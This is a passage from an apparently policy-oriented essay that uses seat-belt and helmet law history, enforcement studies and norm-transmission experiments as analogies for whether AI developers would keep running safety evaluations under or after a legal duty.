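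Parliament heard his case in the 1986 debate, mostly from Lawrence and another Conservative, Gary Waller. They wanted to count deaths alone, because the police record nearly every death but miss most serious injuries to cyclists. The figures for deaths alone were less favourable to the law than the combined figures. Harvey and Durbin had found strong evidence of an increase, of about 40%, in the number of cyclists killed in collisions with cars. They had also found a sharp rise in deaths among rear passengers, which they left as an "unexplained mystery". They doubted that worse driving was to blame, because serious injuries should then have risen too, and they had not.

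Waller also pointed to drink-driving. The police began using a new breath-testing machine in 1983, and deaths between 10 pm and 4 am fell by 23%, compared with 3% at other times of day. If the campaign against drink-driving caused most of that fall, Harvey and Durbin's estimate of the effect of seat belts wrongly included some of it.

Several MPs replied that, by Adams's logic, cars should have no brakes. This was a poor reply, because it shows only that his conclusion is unwelcome, and Lawrence had already observed that drivers with better brakes brake later. Mackay, in *Seat Belt Use Under Voluntary and Mandatory Conditions*, found no relation between speed and belt use among drivers in 1982. This is somewhat better evidence, but it compares cautious people who chose to wear belts with people who did not, while Adams's claim was about what the same driver does after putting one on.

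Mitchell's replies were stronger. Deaths had started to fall in February 1983, when the law began, before the breath-testing machines arrived in May. More passengers had probably moved to the back seat to avoid wearing a belt, which would raise deaths there without any change in driving. He also explained that the government's estimate of 200 lives saved a year was a worst case, because it attributed the extra deaths among cyclists, pedestrians and rear passengers to the law. Without that assumption, the estimate was between 450 and 500.

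Shannon and Szatmari (1994), in *Seat-belt legislation and risk homeostasis*, compared injuries to cyclists and pedestrians before and after the law in collisions with vehicles it covered and vehicles it did not. More cycling or worse weather should affect collisions with lorries as well as cars, but overconfidence among belted drivers should affect only collisions with vehicles under the law. The raw figures give Adams some support. Waller noted that cyclist and pedestrian deaths had risen in collisions with cars and light vans but not with heavy goods vehicles. The government accepted in the Lords that the combined figures for deaths and serious injuries had the same pattern, though it attributed this to other causes, such as the long-term trend in pedestrian casualties (Hansard, 1986).

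The protection for people in the front seats is therefore well established. The law may have shifted some risk to cyclists, and the net number of lives saved is less certain than ministers suggested, though it was certainly well below the 1,000 a year that a minister had forecast in 1977. The dispute matters for AI because a company that trusts its evaluations may build or release models it would otherwise have held back. A similar dispute about AI would be much harder to settle, because serious AI accidents are too few for a before-and-after study. British statisticians had thousands of casualties a month to work with and still could not explain all of them.

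The Commons voted by 217 to 25 to keep the law, and the Lords agreed. Mitchell told MPs that he had originally doubted the case for compulsion but that the evidence had changed his mind. Lawrence had asked for another three-year trial, but the amendment did not allow for one.

### The slower change in the back seats

Parliament extended the duty to wear a seat belt to children in the back in 1989 and to adults in the back in 1991. The 1991 extension is a useful comparison with the 1983 law because the country, the police and the required action were the same. Wearing in the back rose only from 10% to 40% when the 1991 law took effect, according to *Thirty years of seatbelt safety*. Among adults in the back, it was still 54% in England in 1999 and had reached 83.8% in England and Wales by 2021, according to the Department for Transport's *Seatbelt wearing rates* (2024), whereas front-seat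 wearing had passed that level in the first month of the 1983 law.

Public opinion does not explain the difference. MPs signed a motion (UK Parliament, 1990) citing a Gallup survey in which 82% of people favoured compulsory rear belts, when only 11% of adults used them where they were available. Only around half had supported the front-seat law, yet compliance with it was far higher. This counts against Mitchell's theory that the law worked because people had already made up their minds.

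In a survey by TRL, the former government road laboratory, nearly everyone knew about the front-seat law, but only three-quarters knew that adults in the back also had to wear belts. Most thought that going without a rear belt was not particularly serious or dangerous, and that the police rarely stopped anyone for it. In April 1996 observers saw 47% of women and 37% of men in the back wearing a belt.

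Light policing can't fully explain the slow rise in rear-belt wearing, since the police had prosecuted few people in the front seats either. Perhaps light policing mattered more where people saw little danger. The share of people already wearing belts may also have mattered. In January 1983 a driver would have seen half of other drivers wearing belts, while a rear passenger in 1991 would have seen one in ten other rear passengers wearing them. Cooter's tipping model predicts that the same law will do much more in the first case. Part of the slow rise may just come from old cars leaving the road, since manufacturers did not have to fit rear belts until 1987.

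If starting levels matter this much, a legal duty should work quickly for tests that about half of AI developers already run. It might do far less for a practice that is still rare, such as reporting near misses to outsiders, even if nearly everyone says they favour it.

### Taxis and vans

The Department for Transport's 2023 survey found that 97.6% of drivers in England were wearing belts. It covered 25 sites on weekdays only and used an infra-red camera on a marked vehicle, which may have led drivers who noticed it to buckle up. The share of drivers without belts was 0.9% in cars, 19.5% in taxis and 22.4% in private hire vehicles, such as minicabs.

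Taxi drivers are exempt while they are looking for a fare, answering a call or carrying a passenger, and minicab drivers are exempt only while carrying a passenger. About 80% of the taxi drivers were wearing belts anyway, which suggests that habit or concern for their own safety matters more than fear of a fine. But they were about twenty times as likely as car drivers to be unbelted.

This evidence is weak. The department warns that it saw very few taxis, and a photograph doesn't show whether the driver was exempt at that moment. Minicab drivers had the slightly worse rate despite their narrower exemption, but this may be chance.

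Belt wearing in vans fits less well with the idea that repetition creates habit. In October 1983 van occupants wore belts 81% of the time, compared with 95% for car occupants, and RoSPA puts wearing in vehicles such as vans at 69% in 2009. The exemption for local delivery rounds explains some of the lower wearing. But delivery drivers get into their seats far more often than commuters do, so their habit should be stronger. Perhaps the belt becomes a nuisance when every trip lasts two minutes, and drivers get used to skipping it instead. Engineers who save new snapshots of a model many times a day might likewise get used to skipping a slow test.

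### Why so many of the dead are unbelted

If so few people go without a belt, they should make up a small share of those killed. Suppose that a fraction u of people in cars are unbelted, that belts prevent a fraction e of deaths, and that everyone is equally likely to be in a serious crash. The unbelted share of deaths is then:

u ÷ (u + (1 − u) × (1 − e))

If 2% of people in cars are unbelted and belts prevent 60% of deaths, unbelted people should make up 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.4), or about 5%, of those killed. The actual figure for 2024 was 25%, according to the Department for Transport's *Proposed changes to penalties for motoring offences* (2026). A share that high would require either about 12% of people in cars to be unbelted, or the 2% to get into potentially fatal crashes about six and a half times as often as everyone else.

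In the department's survey, male and female car drivers wore belts at the same rate, 99.1%. Yet between 2018 and 2022, 30% of the men killed in cars were unbelted, compared with 14% of the women. Men who don't wear belts seem to drive at times and places the survey missed, or to drive more dangerously, or both. Among those killed, 34% of people aged 17 to 29 were unbelted, compared with 11% of those aged 60 and over.

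The survey mostly missed night driving. The department surveyed three sites in the evening, stopping at midnight, and found a slightly lower wearing rate than by day. Among people killed between 8 pm and 6 am, 41% were unbelted, compared with 16% during the rest of the day. PACTS (2025) finds that going without a belt is especially common between 10 pm and 4 am, and describes it as often a repeated habit rather than a lapse.

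The total also includes deaths in rear seats, which the 2023 survey did not cover. If 16% of adults in the back are unbelted, as in 2021, and rear belts prevent 44% of deaths, the same formula gives an unbelted share of about 26% among rear passengers killed, assuming their drivers are no worse than others. The AA puts the actual share at 40%. However, rear seats can't explain most of the gap, because the department found little difference between drivers and passengers in the share of those killed who were unbelted.

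The police data also do not show whether nearly half of those killed were wearing a belt, and the 25% refers only to the rest. Even if everyone in the unknown cases had worn a belt, the unbelted share would still be about 13%, well above 5%. The official figure may instead be too low. PACTS obtained more than 1,000 records from specialist police collision units and found that 31% of those killed in 2018 were unbelted, when the official figure was 26%.

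A wearing rate of 98% can make roads seem safer than they are, because the 2% who don't wear belts are concentrated where crashes are most likely. A regulator who counted completed AI evaluations could overestimate safety in the same way, since a company might test 98% of its models and skip the one it was rushing out to match a rival.

### The 2026 proposal for penalty points

Not wearing a belt currently carries a fixed penalty of £100, or a fine of up to £500 if the case goes to court. It carries no penalty points, which can eventually lead to a driver losing their licence. In January 2026 the government proposed three points for drivers who don't wear a belt or who leave a child unrestrained. Ministers were already considering the idea more than three years earlier, according to Road Safety GB's *Government considers penalty points for seatbelt offences* (2022).

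Four decades after the law took effect, almost everyone wears a seat belt, but the police still enforce the law rather than rely on habit. Jervis (2026), in *Seatbelt crisis! 100 drivers a day caught not buckling up*, counts 107,969 enforcement notices between 2023 and 2025. That is about 36,000 a year, nearly five times the number of prosecutions in 1983, although a notice is a lighter measure than a prosecution.

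Government research found that young men who go unbelted do not expect the police to catch them, and expect only a minor punishment if caught. Penalty points would change only the second belief. If Tyler and Nagin are right that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity, more police checks at night would probably persuade more of these men to wear belts than points would.

The consultation closed on 31 March 2026. Earlier that month a minister told Parliament that the government had taken no decisions, as Parallel Parliament's *Safety Belts* (2026) records. In July the Welsh Government (2026) still listed the responses as under review.

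## Road-safety rules that were weakly enforced, evaded or withdrawn

Britain kept its seat-belt law. Elsewhere, police neglected to enforce similar laws for years, drivers disconnected a device meant to make them buckle up, and legislators repealed helmet laws that nearly every motorcyclist had been obeying. These cases show more clearly than the British one which steps in the seat-belt argument need enforcement, and whether people keep complying once nobody makes them.

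### Belt laws in Canada

A seat-belt law worked at once in the Australian state of Victoria before one did in Britain. According to IIHS's *With publicity and education, traffic safety laws can change behavior* (2001), belt use there rose from 18–26% to 75% in towns and 64% on rural roads after the state passed the world's first such law in 1970. North American laws did not have the same effect by themselves.

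Saskatchewan's law took effect in 1977 with a $20 fine. *Saskatchewan Seatbelt Law Turns 40* (2017), a release from SGI, the province's public insurer, reports that belt use rose from 25% before the law to 57% in 1978. The law alone therefore left a large minority unbelted. Belt use reached about 90% only in 1990, two years after the police began to concentrate on belts. Policing may not explain all of the later rise, because there was no comparison group and cars without belts were leaving the road throughout those years.

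In British Columbia, seat-belt use rose when a belt law took effect in November 1977, then fell. Watson (1986), in *The Effectiveness of Increased Police Enforcement as a General Deterrent*, reports that 33% of drivers wore belts just before the law and 72% just after. By March 1981 the figure had dropped to 52%, erasing about half the gain. Watson attributes the drop to drivers realising that the police were unlikely to catch them. A driver who made three trips a day would have had more than 3,000 chances to form the habit between the law's introduction and March 1981, so repeated trips under a belt law do not reliably produce one. However, some of those drivers may never have worn a belt regularly enough to form a habit. Roadside counts don't distinguish lapsed wearers from occasional ones.

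Seat-belt use in Britain did not fall in the same way, even though police prosecuted few people. This may be because use there passed 90% within a month, so drivers saw almost nobody without a belt, whereas in British Columbia more than a quarter of drivers ignored the law from the start. This explanation fits Cooter's tipping model, but two cases can't establish it.

Watson then tested enforcement directly in a town where the police had been issuing few tickets. For two weeks, newspaper advertisements and radio spots warned residents about fines. For the next two weeks the police were to step up ticketing, and in the first of them they charged thirty times as many people as before. Observers checked 399 drivers at each stage:

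| | Drivers wearing belts |
|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 44.6% |
| After the publicity | 62.7% |
| After the ticketing | 74.4% |
| Ten weeks later | 71.4% |

In a comparison town, seat-belt use fell from 60.9% to 56.6% over the whole period, apparently because the police there had reassigned officers. More than half of the test town's gain came before the main police effort, although officers had started slightly early and national television advertisements about belts happened to be running. A regulator that announced it would read every AI evaluation report next quarter might likewise get much of the benefit before reading one. The ten-week result is weaker evidence of habit than it looks, because police were still issuing more tickets than they used to.

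### What remained in Ottawa after the fear had gone

A programme in Ottawa gives better evidence on habit, because the researchers measured what drivers expected as well as what they did. *Evaluation of the Effects of a Selective Traffic Enforcement Program* (Jonah, Dawson and colleagues, 1981) examines a four-week police campaign with more patrols, more charges and heavy publicity. The researchers recorded belt use and telephoned drivers before the campaign, during it, and one and six months afterwards. They did the same in Kingston, a control city where the police had not changed how they enforced the belt law.

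Belt use in Ottawa rose from 58% to 80% with an enforcement drive and was still 70% after six months, according to National Academies' *The Impact of Legislation, Enforcement, and Sanctions on Safety Belt Use* (2007), a review of such programmes. Yet one month after the drive, drivers thought a charge no more likely than they had before it. If fear of a fine had been the new wearers' only reason for wearing a belt, use should have fallen back to 58%. Habit may well explain why about half of them continued, though a changed view of what other drivers did would have the same effect.

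Drivers in Kingston also came to think they were more likely to be charged, perhaps because the police were catching more people for speeding, but surprisingly they did not wear belts more often. Jonah and colleagues suggest that the perceived risk must pass some threshold before it changes behaviour. A small increase in AI inspections might therefore have no effect.

The effect in Ottawa wore off slowly. When researchers began a second study, belt use stood at 66%. Three more enforcement campaigns, lasting a month, four days and a week, raised it to 84%, while Kingston stayed between 43% and 48%. Belt use slipped after each campaign and then rose a little higher with the next. In a third study, in 1987, it rose from 79% to 87%. The three studies began with belt use at 58%, 66% and 79%, which suggests that each round of enforcement had some lasting effect, although belt use might have risen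 over those years anyway.

Seat-belt use in Elmira, New York State, rose with each of two campaigns and then fell within months. The campaigns, about five months apart, relied mostly on publicity and warnings, with tickets in only one week. Belt use rose from 49% to 77% with the first campaign, fell to 66% within two months, rose to 80% with the second and was down to 60% eight months later. Canadian officials, whose own programmes had also needed repeated campaigns to sustain the gains, recommended two campaigns a year in every province.

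Enforcement also raised belt use mainly at the times and places where drivers encountered it. The 1987 enforcement campaign in Ottawa took place by day, and belt use among people leaving bars late at night stayed at 61%. In Halifax, Nova Scotia, police checked drivers at night near bars. Belt use among bar customers rose from 54% to 63%, while daytime use did not change. In Moncton, where daytime use had been much lower, belt use rose both by day and by night. An AI company whose inspectors look only at tests before public release could similarly see no improvement in its checks on models used internally.

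Knowing about a law is not enough to make people obey it. In *Pattern of seat belt use by drivers in Trinidad and Tobago*, a survey of 959 drivers, 96% knew of the belt law and 88% knew of the fine, but only 32% always wore a belt. Of those who compared themselves with other drivers, 54% thought others wore belts less than they did. People who expect so little of each other don't have much of a norm to follow.

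Warnings without fines had a modest effect on the San Carlos Apache reservation in Arizona. *Reducing Motor Vehicle-Related Injuries at an Arizona Indian Reservation* reports front-seat belt use of 19% before a new tribal law, 30% during three months when police only gave warnings, and 47% in the first full year of tickets. Some of the later rise might have happened over time anyway, but belt use had been below 20% for years before the law.

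### Strong and weak belt laws in the United States

In 35 American states, police may stop a car solely because somebody in the front is not wearing a belt. In nearly all the others, they can issue a ticket for it only after stopping the car for another offence. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), the federal road-safety agency's annual survey, covers 143,212 people in front seats. It estimates belt use at 91.3% overall, 91.9% in the 35 states and the District of Columbia, and 88.7% elsewhere.

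The difference is small, and the margins of error overlap (89.4–93.9% in the first group and 85.7–91.2% in the second). Observers also counted only in daylight, in the weeks just after a national enforcement campaign, "Click It or Ticket", when compliance was likely to be high.

In 2002 the gap was much wider, at 80% against 69%, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). The gap has to shrink as wearing approaches 100% everywhere, so the catch-up in states where the police have less power is weaker support for step 4 of the seat-belt argument than it seems. The share of people not wearing belts is a fairer comparison. In 2002 it was 55% larger in the states with weak laws (31% against 20%), and in 2025 it was still 40% larger (11.3% against 8.1%). Many states also moved from the weak group to the strong one in between, so the two years don't compare the same groups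 of states.

States with strong laws may differ in other ways, too. *Reconsidering the effects of seat belt laws and their enforcement status* contends that earlier studies greatly overestimated the effect of belt laws because they ignored other changes happening at the same time. It also finds strong evidence for "selective recruitment", the idea that careful drivers comply with a law more readily than those most likely to crash. The late-night drivers in Ottawa fit this well. Likewise, the companies that comply most readily with an AI law might be those already inclined to test.

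New Hampshire is the best American evidence that a practice can spread without a legal duty. Adults there may legally ride unbelted, yet Insurance Journal (2016) reported that 69.5% of people wore belts, compared with 88.5% nationally. Before any American state had a belt law, the national rate was only about 14%, according to Science Serving Society's *Occupant protection*. Most people in New Hampshire evidently came to wear belts without a law requiring adults to do so, though national campaigns, better belts and neighbouring states' belt laws helped. The 19-point gap between the state and national rates is a rough guide to what a law adds.

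High compliance can also fall while a law remains in place. The Michigan Office of Highway Safety Planning's *Michigan seat belt use rate rose in 2025* (2026) reports that seat-belt use reached a record 97.9% in 2009 but ranged from 92.0% to 94.5% between 2015 and 2024. Use was still high, but the share of people not wearing belts had more than doubled, from 2.1% to at least 5.5%.

### A car that would not start

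In the early 1970s, cars in the United States had a buzzer and a light to remind drivers to buckle up, and many drivers stopped both by knotting the belt or fastening it behind the seat. From August 1973, NHTSA required new cars of the 1974 model year to have a starter interlock, an automated gate that let the engine start only if the driver sat down and then fastened the belt or pulled it out by more than four inches.

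The interlock raised belt use at first. A survey in 19 cities found that 67% of drivers wore belts in 1974 models, compared with 28% in 1973 models that had only the buzzer. But many owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock, and belt use in those cars declined. The Transportation Research Board concludes that these drivers never developed the intended habit.

Congress soon barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks. The device annoyed people who had little faith in it. No state yet had a belt law, belts were uncomfortable, and many drivers thought them dangerous. Drivers could not idle the engine or move the car along a driveway without buckling up. NHTSA had also introduced the interlock without proper field trials. The one study it had funded beforehand used rental cars, and a third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. In the same study, drivers with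 an interlock wore belts on 56% of trips, barely more than the 49–51% for drivers with only a reminder.

In the backlash against the interlock, Congress also banned NHTSA from requiring continuous buzzers, leaving only a chime and a light that lasted four to eight seconds. When researchers tested an eight-second version in rental cars, 13.1% of drivers wore belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. Three decades later, the agency and the carmakers were still wary of intrusive belt technology.

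An AI law could provoke a similar reaction if it required gates before staff had accepted the checks those gates enforce. Engineers could also bypass a software gate far more easily than motorists could rewire a car. But a gate inside an AI company needs the support of only one organisation, whereas NHTSA had to win over millions of car owners.

Alcohol ignition locks are harder to evade, but they still do not seem to create a lasting habit of driving sober. Authorities order some convicted drink-drivers to fit one, and the car starts only after the driver passes a breath test. Drivers reoffend less while the lock is in the car, but drink-driving returns once it is removed.

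This relapse is less surprising given that the driver has blown into a tube hundreds of times without having to decide for himself whether he was fit to drive. An engineer whose software blocks every untested model may similarly get no practice in stopping a release herself. Convicted drink-drivers are an unusually difficult group, so other people might not relapse. But the drivers' relapse is still a reason to keep a successful gate in place rather than treat it as training.

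### Whether attitudes follow behaviour

People might keep obeying a law after enforcement stops if they have come to agree with it. Steptoe, Wardle and colleagues (2002), in *Seatbelt use, attitudes, and changes in legislation*, looked for such a change in attitude among university students in 13 European countries. They compared anonymous questionnaires from 10,576 students in 1990 and 10,294 in 2000. Over that decade, reported belt use rose from 63% to 73% among men and from 66% to 77% among women.

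The increases were largest where governments had acted. UCL's *Stronger 'buckle up' laws change attitudes among young drivers* (2002) reports that belt use rose from 56% to 80% in Spain, from 25% to 76% in Poland and from 30% to 94% in Portugal, all of which had passed new laws for front seats. In Greece, Hungary and Ireland, where enforcement became stricter, it rose by 7 to 32 percentage points. Belt use changed little in all but one of the countries that had changed neither their laws nor their enforcement.

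Students' opinions of seat belts had also improved most in the countries where wearing had risen most. Steptoe thought the law had probably changed behaviour first, with attitudes following once students found that wearing a belt was less trouble than they had expected. He acknowledged that the data could not show which changed first.

If Portuguese drivers had become more worried about crashes during the 1990s, they would have worn belts more, valued them more and put up with a stricter law, and the two surveys would have looked the same. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to question the same people several times, starting before the law, and see whether their behaviour or their opinions changed first, but Steptoe and colleagues surveyed two different groups of students, ten years apart.

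Self-reports may also overstate belt use. Zambon, Fedeli and colleagues (2008), in *Seat belt use among rear passengers*, note that people in front seats report wearing belts more often than observers see them wearing one. A new law might widen that gap by making people more embarrassed to admit they don't wear one. The students' answers did correlate closely with national surveys (r = 0.91), so the rise in wearing is probably real. But that comparison did not test their stated opinions, which may also have shifted to match the law.

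Enforcement can also turn people against a rule. Jonah's team in Ottawa discussed some unexpected changes in drivers' opinions as reactance, the tendency to resist pressure. Doing evaluations might lead an AI company's staff to value them or to resent them, and a survey taken years later would not show how either view arose.

### When the law goes away

If drivers or riders come to believe in a safety measure by using it, most of them should keep using it after the law requiring it is repealed. American motorcycle-helmet laws provide an unusually direct test. *Federally mandating motorcycle helmets in the United States* describes how a 1966 act made federal road-safety money depend on states having such laws, so that by 1975 every state but California had one. Congress then removed the condition, and states could repeal their laws without losing the money.

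Louisiana restored a helmet law for all riders in 1982, limited it in 1999 to riders under 18 and adults without $10,000 of medical insurance, and extended it to all riders again in 2004. The Louisiana Highway Safety Commission's *Seat belt motorcycle helmet survey 2016* gives the rates of helmet use that observers recorded at the roadside. Ulmer and Preusser's *Evaluation of the repeal of motorcycle helmet laws in Kentucky and Louisiana* found that Kentucky's repeal in 1998 had a similar result to Louisiana's 1999 change. Nebraska had a helmet law from 1989 until 2024, when it was repealed for most adults, according to Nebraska DOT's *Nebraska Motorcycle Fatalities* (2024). Nebraska voters also rejected a seat-belt law in 1986.

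| Rule withdrawn | People complying under the rule | People complying afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky helmets, 1998 | nearly all riders | about 50% |
| Louisiana helmets, 1999 | 97–100% of riders | 46–59% over the next five years |
| Nebraska helmets, 2024 | 84% of injured riders at five trauma centres | 20% |
| Nebraska seat belts, 1986 | 45% in 1985 | 32% in 1992 |

Helmet use in Louisiana fell within a year of the repeal, after 17 years in which almost every rider had worn a helmet. When the state restored the law, use rose from 57.7% to 99.3% within a year. For about four in ten riders, neither habit nor the example of others was enough without the law. Granovetter's crowd of 100 would have kept complying after the repeal, because each member could still see 99 others doing so. The repeal must therefore have changed what riders wanted to do, or what they expected of each other,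 as well as removing the fine.

New riders can't account for most of the fall in helmet use. Registrations rose by 20% after the repeals in Kentucky and Louisiana. Even if none of the additional riders had worn a helmet and all the existing riders had kept wearing theirs, helmet use would have been about 83% (100 ÷ 120). Not all of the half who kept wearing helmets did so voluntarily, since Louisiana still required them for minors and uninsured adults.

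After Michigan partly repealed its motorcycle helmet law in 2012, helmet use among riders in police-reported crashes fell by 24%, according to Insurance Journal (2016).

High compliance before a repeal can be partly for show. NHTSA's *Florida's Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal* describes a 1998 survey, two years before Florida's repeal, in which virtually every rider wore a helmet but 35% of them wore one that did not meet the federal safety standard. A regulator who only counted helmets would have missed this ritual compliance.

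Nebraska's experience with belts is closer to the British case but harder to interpret. The figures come from a senator arguing for a new law in 1992 (Nebraska Legislature, 1992). Belt use had been 23% before the original law, so some of the gain outlasted the law. But the law had lasted only about a year and most people were never persuaded by it, so there was little time for a habit to form and little of a norm to preserve. The state's current belt law took effect in 1993. In 2024 belt use there was 80.2%, compared with 91.2% nationally, according to Nebraska DOT's *Nebraska Seat Belt Usage Rate vs. Fatality Rate* (2025).

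Massachusetts voters also repealed a belt law in 1986, by 53% to 47%, although 61% of respondents to a telephone survey that summer had said they would vote to keep it. *Repeal of the Massachusetts Seat Belt Law* (Hingson, Levenson and colleagues, 1988) found that 15% of these supporters later voted for repeal, while only 4% of opponents voted to keep the law. People who tell a pollster they favour a safety rule may not defend it when somebody campaigns against it, and the same could be true of AI companies that publicly welcome regulation.

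Helmet use may be harder to sustain without a law than belt use. A helmet is hot and bulky, and the rider has to carry it after parking, while a belt stays in the car and takes seconds to fasten. Many people ride only in good weather, so they get less practice. Riders' organisations also fought helmet laws in court as a violation of personal liberty, so opponents of the laws could win a group's approval by riding bareheaded. Drivers who don't wear belts have no comparable group. Repealing Britain's belt law might therefore reduce belt use much less than Louisiana's repeal reduced helmet use.

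Like wearing a helmet, running a safety evaluation remains a burden however often people do it, and this is probably the similarity that matters most. A researcher who has run fifty rounds still needs computing power and time for the next one. Small tasks such as logging a near miss are more like fastening a seat belt, and people would be more likely to keep doing them if the legal duty lapsed.

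## Experiments on whether habits and norms survive a change of members

Roadside counts show that about four in ten Louisiana riders stopped wearing helmets after the repeal, but not how new riders learned what the others did. Experimenters can watch this kind of learning directly by introducing a practice to a small group, replacing the members one at a time and recording what the newcomers do. These experiments are more relevant to AI companies than most road-safety research is, because AI companies hire quickly. Other experiments measure how long a habit takes to form and whether a law changes what people think of an act.

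### How long a daily act takes to become automatic

The 66-day figure from Lally and colleagues comes from a 12-week study of 96 volunteers, nearly all postgraduates. Each chose something healthy that they did not already do, such as eating fruit with lunch or running for 15 minutes before dinner, and tied it to an event that happened once a day. They were meant to log on every day, report whether they had done it and rate how automatic it felt, on a scale from 0 to 42. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's ratings:

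automaticity on day x = a − b × e^(−cx)

Here a is the level at which the ratings flatten out, b is how far they rise to reach it, and c is how fast they rise. At the median c, the remaining gap halves about every 17 days, so the early repetitions produce most of the increase.

The curve fitted well for only 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data, and the median of 66 days applies to those 39. A quarter of them took less than 39 days and a quarter took more than 102. The study lasted 84 days, so the longest time, 254 days, is an extrapolation. Missing a single day made almost no difference. People who chose exercise took a median of 91 days, compared with 59 for drinking and 65 for eating, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

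About half of the volunteers did not repeat the act consistently enough to form a habit, even though they had chosen it themselves. Engineers whose employer tells them to run a test will often be less keen.

Later research has not made the estimate much more precise. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies with 2,601 participants, but only four measured how long a habit took to form. One of these, by Keller and colleagues, found a median of 59 days for healthy eating, though only 23% of its participants reached the threshold for a habit. Fournier and colleagues found that daily stretching took an average of 106 days to become a habit in the morning and 154 in the evening. Singh and colleagues rated 11 of the 20 studies at high risk of bias. The evidence also rests on people's own reports of how automatic an act feels.

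A stable setting may matter more when a task seems complicated. *Habits, Quick and Easy*, a study of 25 everyday behaviours, found that a stable setting was more closely linked to automatic handwashing among people who found handwashing complex than among those who found it simple. Engineers rarely have a stable setting, because the tools for running evaluations keep changing. All of this research follows habits as they form, so it can't show whether a habit would survive a new job or the end of a legal duty.

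### What people think of an act just over the legal line

Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Law and Norms*, used legal thresholds to separate the effect of a law on people's judgement from the effect of the harm it aims to prevent. Most people would think slightly worse of a driver at 31 mph than of one at 30, and slightly worse of one at 30 than of one at 29, because driving faster is more dangerous. If the legal limit is 30 and the law itself affects their judgement, their opinion should worsen more between 30 and 31 than between 29 and 30.

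*Law and norms* gave about 5,800 people short descriptions of acts on either side of a threshold and asked how socially appropriate each act was. Participants earned money when their answers matched those of others, so they had a reason to report what they thought the norm was and not just their own opinion. An earlier version by Lane and Nosenzo, with the same title, had around 800 participants from Britain and China. It found that laws often, but not always, shift norms. It also found some evidence that the effect was stronger when breaches were more likely to be deliberate and when they could be measured accurately.

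A legal duty to submit an evaluation report by a fixed date meets both conditions fairly well. A duty to test "adequately" does not, because a company can fall short without meaning to and nobody can say exactly what counts as adequate. AI researchers might therefore come to disapprove of late reports much sooner than they disapprove of shallow tests.

Paying participants to match each other's answers could have produced some of the jump, because a legal limit is an obvious answer to choose. Lane and colleagues got similar results with other ways of measuring norms, which makes this less likely. A larger limitation is that participants judged acts in a description and did not have to choose whether to commit them. The results support the claim that a law can change what people expect others to disapprove of. Because the laws were still in force, the results can't show whether the disapproval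 would outlast the law.

### A false norm passed down to newcomers

Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published the classic replacement experiment in 1961. It relies on an illusion called the autokinetic effect, in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. Kashima (2014), in *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, describes a version with groups of three:

1. One real participant sat with two confederates, who were secretly working for the experimenters.
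2. All three watched the light and said aloud how far it had moved. People on their own usually said about 4 inches. The confederates said about 15, and the participant's estimates rose towards theirs.
3. One confederate left and a new participant, who knew nothing of the plan, took the empty place. The group made another round of estimates.
4. The second confederate left in the same way. From then on, the experimenters replaced the participant who had been there longest.

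The groups went on giving large estimates after every original member had gone. Newcomers learned the false norm from people who had themselves been misled by it, and taught it to the next arrivals. But the estimates shrank with each replacement, and about five generations after the last confederate left, they were close to the estimates people give on their own.

A simple model shows why a norm can survive the loss of all its founders and still disappear. Suppose each newcomer settles 80% of the way from their own natural estimate to the group's. After n generations, 0.8ⁿ of the original exaggeration remains, which is 33% after five generations and 11% after ten. If newcomers settle 95% of the way, 60% remains after ten generations, so a small difference in how closely newcomers copy the group has a large effect later.

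Jacobs and Campbell blamed the decline on "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction". Each newcomer heard the others say 15 inches but also saw the light for themselves. In an AI team close to a release, the natural direction is probably to test less, because every new engineer feels the delay and few see an accident that a test prevented. But testing has real value, unlike saying 15 inches, so a team that sometimes finds serious faults will probably keep testing for longer.

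With some arbitrary practices, people have no reason to drift toward any particular alternative. In *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties*, Caldwell and Smith (2012) had groups communicate by drawing while continually replacing the most experienced members. The drawings quickly turned into symbols, and the groups kept using these symbols as the members changed. A newcomer who drew something else would only have confused people. For the same reason, a shared format for incident reports should survive turnover more easily than the willingness to write them.

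### Easy strategies outlast hard ones

Karl Weick and David Gilfillan suspected that the autokinetic norm had faded because it was worse than the alternative, so in 1971 they tested two strategies that could both solve a group task. Three people who could not talk to each other each chose a number, and the numbers had to add up to a target. Weick and Gilfillan taught the founding members either an easy strategy or a more complicated one, then replaced the members one at a time.

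Groups passed the easy strategy down faithfully over many generations but soon dropped the complicated one. Newcomers saw experienced players using the complicated strategy, but they had no reason to keep making the extra effort when it brought no better results.

Engineers may treat a three-day evaluation the same way if a two-hour test nearly always gives the same answer. The comparison is imperfect, because the players could see that the complicated strategy did no better, whereas the advantage of a thorough evaluation might show up only once in fifty models. A team with high turnover may have no one left who remembers that case.

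### Attaching a practice to an office

Lynne Zucker used the same illusion in 1977 but varied what participants believed about the group. First, a confederate sat with a real participant and gave large estimates. The confederate then left, and a newcomer joined the participant, who was now the experienced member. Each newcomer later took that role for the next one.

Zucker gave all participants the same task. She told some only that they were solving a problem in a group, and others that they were in a model organisation, where people come and go but the work continues. In a third version, she also gave the experienced member the title "Light Operator".

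Participants passed on the large estimates more faithfully when they thought they were in an organisation, and most faithfully when the estimates came from someone who held an office. In related experiments, the more official the setting, the better the estimates lasted into a later session and the harder it was for a new person to talk participants out of them. In the simple model, the office holder's title raised the copying rate closer to 100%.

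This is the most encouraging result for a company whose staff change quickly. Zucker (1987) later described an institutional practice as one that people treat as a rule and that belongs to a formal structure, not to particular individuals. Anthropic's post of Responsible Scaling Officer fits this description. If the current officer leaves, the successor takes over the duties with the post, without having to convince anyone that they matter. A legal duty could help by requiring companies to create such posts.

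But the Light Operator's estimates were wrong, and newcomers trusted them over their own eyes because of the title. If a company puts a senior person in charge of a particular test, staff may likewise keep running it long after it no longer suits current models. Putting someone formally in charge of a practice makes it last whether or not it is still useful, so this protects much better against staff forgetting the practice than against their following it as a ritual.

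### What the people who leave tell their successors

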